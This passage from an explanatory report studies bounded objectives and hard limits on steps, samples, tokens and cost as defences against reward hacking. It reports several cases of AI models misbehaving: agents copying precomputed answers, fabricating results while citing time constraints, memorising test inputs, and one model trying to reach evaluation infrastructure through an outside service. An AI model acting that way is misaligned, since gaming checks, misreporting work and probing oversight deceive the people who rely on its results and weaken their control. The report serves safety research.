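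Taylor's guarantee covered only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. Lack of data may be part of the reason. Hopper had 3,835 recorded attempts but Video Pinball had only 380, so q = 0.01 would leave about 38 attempts to imitate for Hopper and about 4 for Video Pinball. A network trained on so few examples may differ a lot from the quantilizer it is supposed to approximate.

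### Language models that drifted from bounded goals

Designers can also state a bounded goal in a prompt. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, would keep to such goals over 100 steps. At each step, the model saw a few numbers, replied with one or two more and received its rewards as text. The full history stayed visible. There were four kinds of task:

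- **Sustainability:** harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more of them are left.
- **One level to maintain:** eat enough to keep an internal level near its target, despite random changes.
- **Two levels to maintain:** do the same for two independent levels.
- **Two resources to balance:** divide up to 10 units of harvesting per step between two resources, each of which brings less reward as more of it accumulates.

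The rewards matched the intended goals, so a model could not gain by exploiting them. Eating too much lowered the reward, and when a level was too high, the best action was to wait. Each model had ten attempts at each task.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one level far past its target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began overeating for one of them, and that level ended 227 above target. In another, it chose 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions until it was choosing 325 and the level was nearly 11,000 above target.

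The balancing task produced a different failure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first resource and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward grew with the logarithm of each total, for example, another unit of the neglected resource would have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that balance was beneficial helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o-mini began with an even split and was harvesting only the second resource by step 6.

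The sustainability failures were milder. GPT-4o-mini let the potatoes reach their maximum and then harvested too few, repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 for no apparent reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many, which slowed regrowth but did not exhaust the supply.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in a forum post accompanying *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they had switched to maximizing. They add that averages can hide the problem because the failures started at different steps, and a model might favour the first resource in one run and the second in another, so the average of several badly unbalanced runs could look balanced.

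One proposed explanation is that the models increasingly continued the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the instructions. The run of 15, 20, 25 and 30 looks very much like such a pattern. Another is that training usually adds different rewards together, so a large gain on one can make up for neglecting another. That might explain the unbalanced harvests, but it doesn't explain overeating, which lowered the reward for the same level the model was raising. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation but doesn't explain why the runaway behaviour appeared only with two objectives.

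Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often they occurred, so the experiment shows only that this kind of drift happens. Both models are also well behind current ones. Neither was trained on these rewards, so the results are only weak evidence about bounded objectives used in training. They do show that describing a limit in a prompt does not create a force that grows as the model moves past it.

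*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models as agents in a stock-trading simulation. In the original setting, they were generally better than older models at resisting drift from their assigned goal toward a competing one, but many could still be swayed by the history in their context. In one experiment, the history showed the same agent pursuing profit before its instructions switched to an environmental goal. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably made the switch, while results for other families varied widely. More explicit instructions helped some models. The experiments support the idea that a model's earlier actions can outweigh its stated goal, though they did not involve caps or targets.

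## Hard limits on training steps, samples, compute and time

A hard limit stops a system after a fixed number of steps, samples, tokens, hours or dollars. It doesn't change what the system aims for, as caps, targets and quantilizers do, and it has no effect until the system reaches it. A training run with a limit of 1,000 steps makes the same first 1,000 updates as an otherwise identical run without one. If those updates lead toward a reward hack, the limit only determines how far the policy gets.

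A limit of 1,000 training steps holds however large the reward is, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty of any fixed strength. A hard limit also works without a reference policy or an estimate of uncertainty. The designer still has to choose what to count and where to stop, and both choices are difficult without the true reward.

### Stopping training early

Early stopping means ending a training run while the proxy reward is still rising, or going back to a copy of the model saved during that rise. Ideally, training would end where the true reward peaks, but the proxy reward may keep rising past that point, as it did in the *Rubric Dropout* runs.

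Developers can have people or a stronger model grade a sample of answers from each saved copy, but small samples make the peak hard to see. If graders compare 400 pairs of answers from two copies, the result has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. Reusing a stopping point from an earlier run takes less work, but it is only safe if the proxy and training method are much the same.

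The number of steps also roughly indicates how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, doubling the step limit would have allowed about four times the KL divergence.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward could differ, without measuring the true reward during training.

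A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers with one entry for each pair of state and action. A reward function is a list of the same length, and a policy's total reward is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree, once any part that no change of policy could affect is removed. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

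The possible occupancy measures form a region with flat sides. An idealized training run moves in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a side, then moves along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises until the run reaches the side, but may fall as the run moves along it.

Suppose training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is φ + θ from the direction of movement, so the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ from the proxy alone, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the largest such gain in any direction. Training should stop once this fraction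 falls below sin θ.

For example, suppose training reaches a side and starts sliding along it at 70° to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos 70°, or 34%, of its fastest rate. Training continues if θ = 10°, which sets the threshold at 17%, but stops if θ = 30°, which sets it at 50%. Stopping avoids a loss of 0.17 units of true reward per unit of distance if the true reward's direction is 100° from the slide, but gives up a gain of 0.77 units if it is 40° from the slide.

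Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path if the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases during training. If that condition fails, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents the decline. Underestimating θ is more serious, because the policy may then end up as bad as one trained without a limit.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it. But using the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. In the other 80.7% of cases, the true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it.

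Using the stopping rule on a language model would require estimates of θ and the distance between occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgments of the true reward could provide θ. From the same assumption, they also derive a penalty that subtracts tan θ times the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy's direction, which changes the direction of training instead of only ending it earlier.

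### What has been proved about limiting capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) claims more broadly that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both avert catastrophe and produce valuable results. The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

One of their theorems concerns an agent that maximizes its proxy perfectly. To keep its expected true reward at or above a safety threshold V, the proxy must carry at least

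(1/p)·[V·log₂(V/v) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The value v is the average true reward from maximizing the best reward function chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = 1 in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. In their example of a coding agent, describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

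The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but still assumes that knowing one group's reward gives no information about another's. People's preferences are much more regular than either version assumes, so the bound may greatly overstate how much information a safe proxy needs.

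The result about limited capability, called Goldilocks' Law, is weaker than its name suggests. It states that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget and some level of optimization pressure let the agent do better than the best policy chosen without information. It assumes that some of the equally good uninformed policies differ in their actual results. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the right level of pressure, and the improvement could be tiny. It also doesn't guarantee that a developer's existing proxy can be made useful in this way.

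The proof constrains the agent with a KL penalty that pulls it toward uninformed policies, rather than with a hard limit. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as a practical way to constrain capabilities, but Goldilocks' Law does not prove that any particular number of training steps is safe.

### Limits on the number of samples

Best-of-n has an obvious hard limit, the number of samples n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how too few samples and too many can both do harm. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

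C/n + ε√n

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy from the reference. If good responses make up a tenth of the reference policy's output, and the comparison policy returns only those, C is 10. The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Too few samples (C/n) | Reward model errors (ε√n) | Total |
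|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best n is on the order of (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here. Huang and colleagues also proved that the shortfall grows with √n in some problems, so the increase is not just an artifact of a loose bound. C and ε vary between prompts, so one fixed n will be too small for some prompts and too large for others, and a developer may have no way to know either value.

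Their alternative separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. The program draws a batch of responses and calculates a cutoff from their scores. It then goes through the responses and returns the first one it accepts, with a probability of acceptance that rises linearly from 0 at the cutoff to 1 at the highest possible score. With a cutoff of 0.6 and a maximum of 1, a response scoring 0.9 has a 75% chance of being accepted when the program reaches it, and one scoring 0.7 has a 25% chance. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, so a suspiciously high score helps much less than it would under best-of-n. In the example from the table, the shortfall would be about √C·ε, or 0.03, and a larger sampling budget does not worsen this guarantee.

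The practical benefit depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics with a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers also used the best penalty strength for the new method but did not tune n for best-of-n.

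Khalaf and colleagues tune the limit directly, using their result that the true reward has at most one peak as n grows. Suppose a response's true reward equals its percentile rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless. The average true reward is then

(n/(n + 1))·0.95ⁿ⁺¹

which is 0.45 for one sample, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.07 for 50. A developer who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop at four.

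The HedgeTune algorithm uses a set of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the selection strength at which true reward peaks. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks among n responses at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. At the best setting, true reward and the proxy's ranking are uncorrelated among the returned responses. Stronger selection still helps if the correlation is positive, and selection has gone too far if it is negative.

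In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. From about 50 samples onward, the tuned soft method achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The method needs true scores only once, for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or an expensive reward model. But if that judge shares the proxy's errors, the calibrated limit will be too high.

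### Counting the wrong thing

A developer can limit the tokens a tool-using agent writes, the steps it takes, the time it runs or the money it spends. Evaluators use several of these limits too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave each agent 15 minutes per task, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) limited the number of steps for writing and improving a program.

Stating a limit in the prompt is much weaker than cutting the agent off at that limit. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) asked models to reason within various token budgets and found only a modest correlation between the requested and actual lengths. Developers need to enforce a limit from somewhere the agent can't reach, since agents may try to get around it. In a similar case, a model in one of UK AISI's tests ran code on an outside service to try to access the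 evaluation infrastructure.

An enforced limit can still apply to the wrong quantity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of about 130 billion output tokens for this problem. He estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the project's problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The table compares the run with a single agent working at the same average rate.

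| Quantity | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| Total agent time | 88 hours | 880,000 hours, or about 100 years |
| Output tokens | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Cost at $50 per million tokens | $650 | $6.5 million |

A limit of four days would have allowed both, and so would a limit of 20 million tokens per agent if the agents shared the work evenly. A limit on total tokens or total spending would have distinguished between them. For example, at these prices a budget of $1 million would have run out after 20 billion tokens, or about 13.5 hours at a steady rate.

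That budget would also have prevented the solution. Another 17 hours of work produced a version that a proof checker verified, so the work was useful and left little room for a hack. OpenAI monitored and isolated the agents throughout and did not rely on elapsed time alone.

### Do longer runs go wrong more often?

Limiting run length reduces reward hacking or error only if longer runs cause them. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which models reasoned for longer about the same questions. Gema and colleagues wrote simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of them correctly with little or no reasoning. When the researchers requested longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code.

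In another task, the same model predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When it reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of real students largely corrected this, so a limit on reasoning would not have been necessary.

The researchers also sampled five answers to each question without setting a budget and ranked them by length. On questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This drop did not appear when the researchers controlled the budget, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than resulted from them. If so, limiting their length might not have improved accuracy much.

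On safety questions, as reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and the cases where it did harm came from tasks that the researchers designed to find them. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

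Longer runs can also change the kind of error a model makes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated consistent errors, which a model repeats on every attempt, from errors that vary between attempts. The varying share grew as models reasoned and acted for longer, on every task and frontier model measured. Systematic reward hacking should produce consistent errors, so this result points more toward accidents. A larger varying share doesn't mean that the total number of errors rose.

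Direct evidence on hacking comes from coding agents. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping the results. Hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates, which they call the reward hacking gap, grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

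More steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the agents kept working. But the gap appeared early in the search, so a lower step limit would not have removed it. The measure also overstates hacking in the usual sense. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs, which is clearly a hack, but other programs may have failed only because their parts did not work together.

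Thaman linked tasks into chains, with each task depending on the output of earlier ones, and found more exploits in longer chains. In chains of five, the average exploit rate was 8.1% on the main tasks and 2.3% on simpler ones. Longer chains give an agent more opportunities to use an exploit, which could explain much of the increase. An agent with a constant 1.7% chance of an exploit on each task would commit at least one in about 8% of five-task chains. Thaman also ran only five chains of each length per model.

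Cheating is common on long tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure alone doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Cheating also makes it hard to measure how long a task a model can handle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

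### Limits that stop honest work first

Hacking a task is often quicker than doing it. In one of Thaman's tests, an agent had to find certain records in a large log file, which took about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two calls. A limit of five calls would have ruled out the honest method but still allowed the hack.

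The same problem occurs on a much larger scale. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, compared attempted exploits with honest runs on the same task and found that the exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens. If an honest run takes 10 million tokens, the exploits take between 0.5 and 4.5 million, so a limit of 5 million would stop the honest run but none of the exploits. The agents had plenty of time, so the checks on their work, rather than a time limit, kept the exploits in the audited tasks from earning any reward.

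A tight deadline might even encourage cheating by making slow, honest work look hopeless. In another of Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It invented the results, submitted an empty model file and cited "time constraints" in its written reasoning. The system prompt did not mention the 15-minute limit, so time pressure may have been an excuse rather than the cause.

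Low step limits are more useful against elaborate hacks than simple ones. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that several sources report exploits becoming longer and more complex, and some attempts in *SWE-Marathon* took more than 30 or 40 steps. A limit of 20 steps would block those attempts, but it would also block any honest solution that needs more than 20.

Closing a loophole sacrifices much less useful work than imposing a hard limit. When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for example by removing agents' access to the file of answers, the exploit rate fell by 88% with no loss in task success. This works only for loopholes that the developer has found. A hard limit also restricts hacks that nobody has anticipated, but it restricts useful work along with them.
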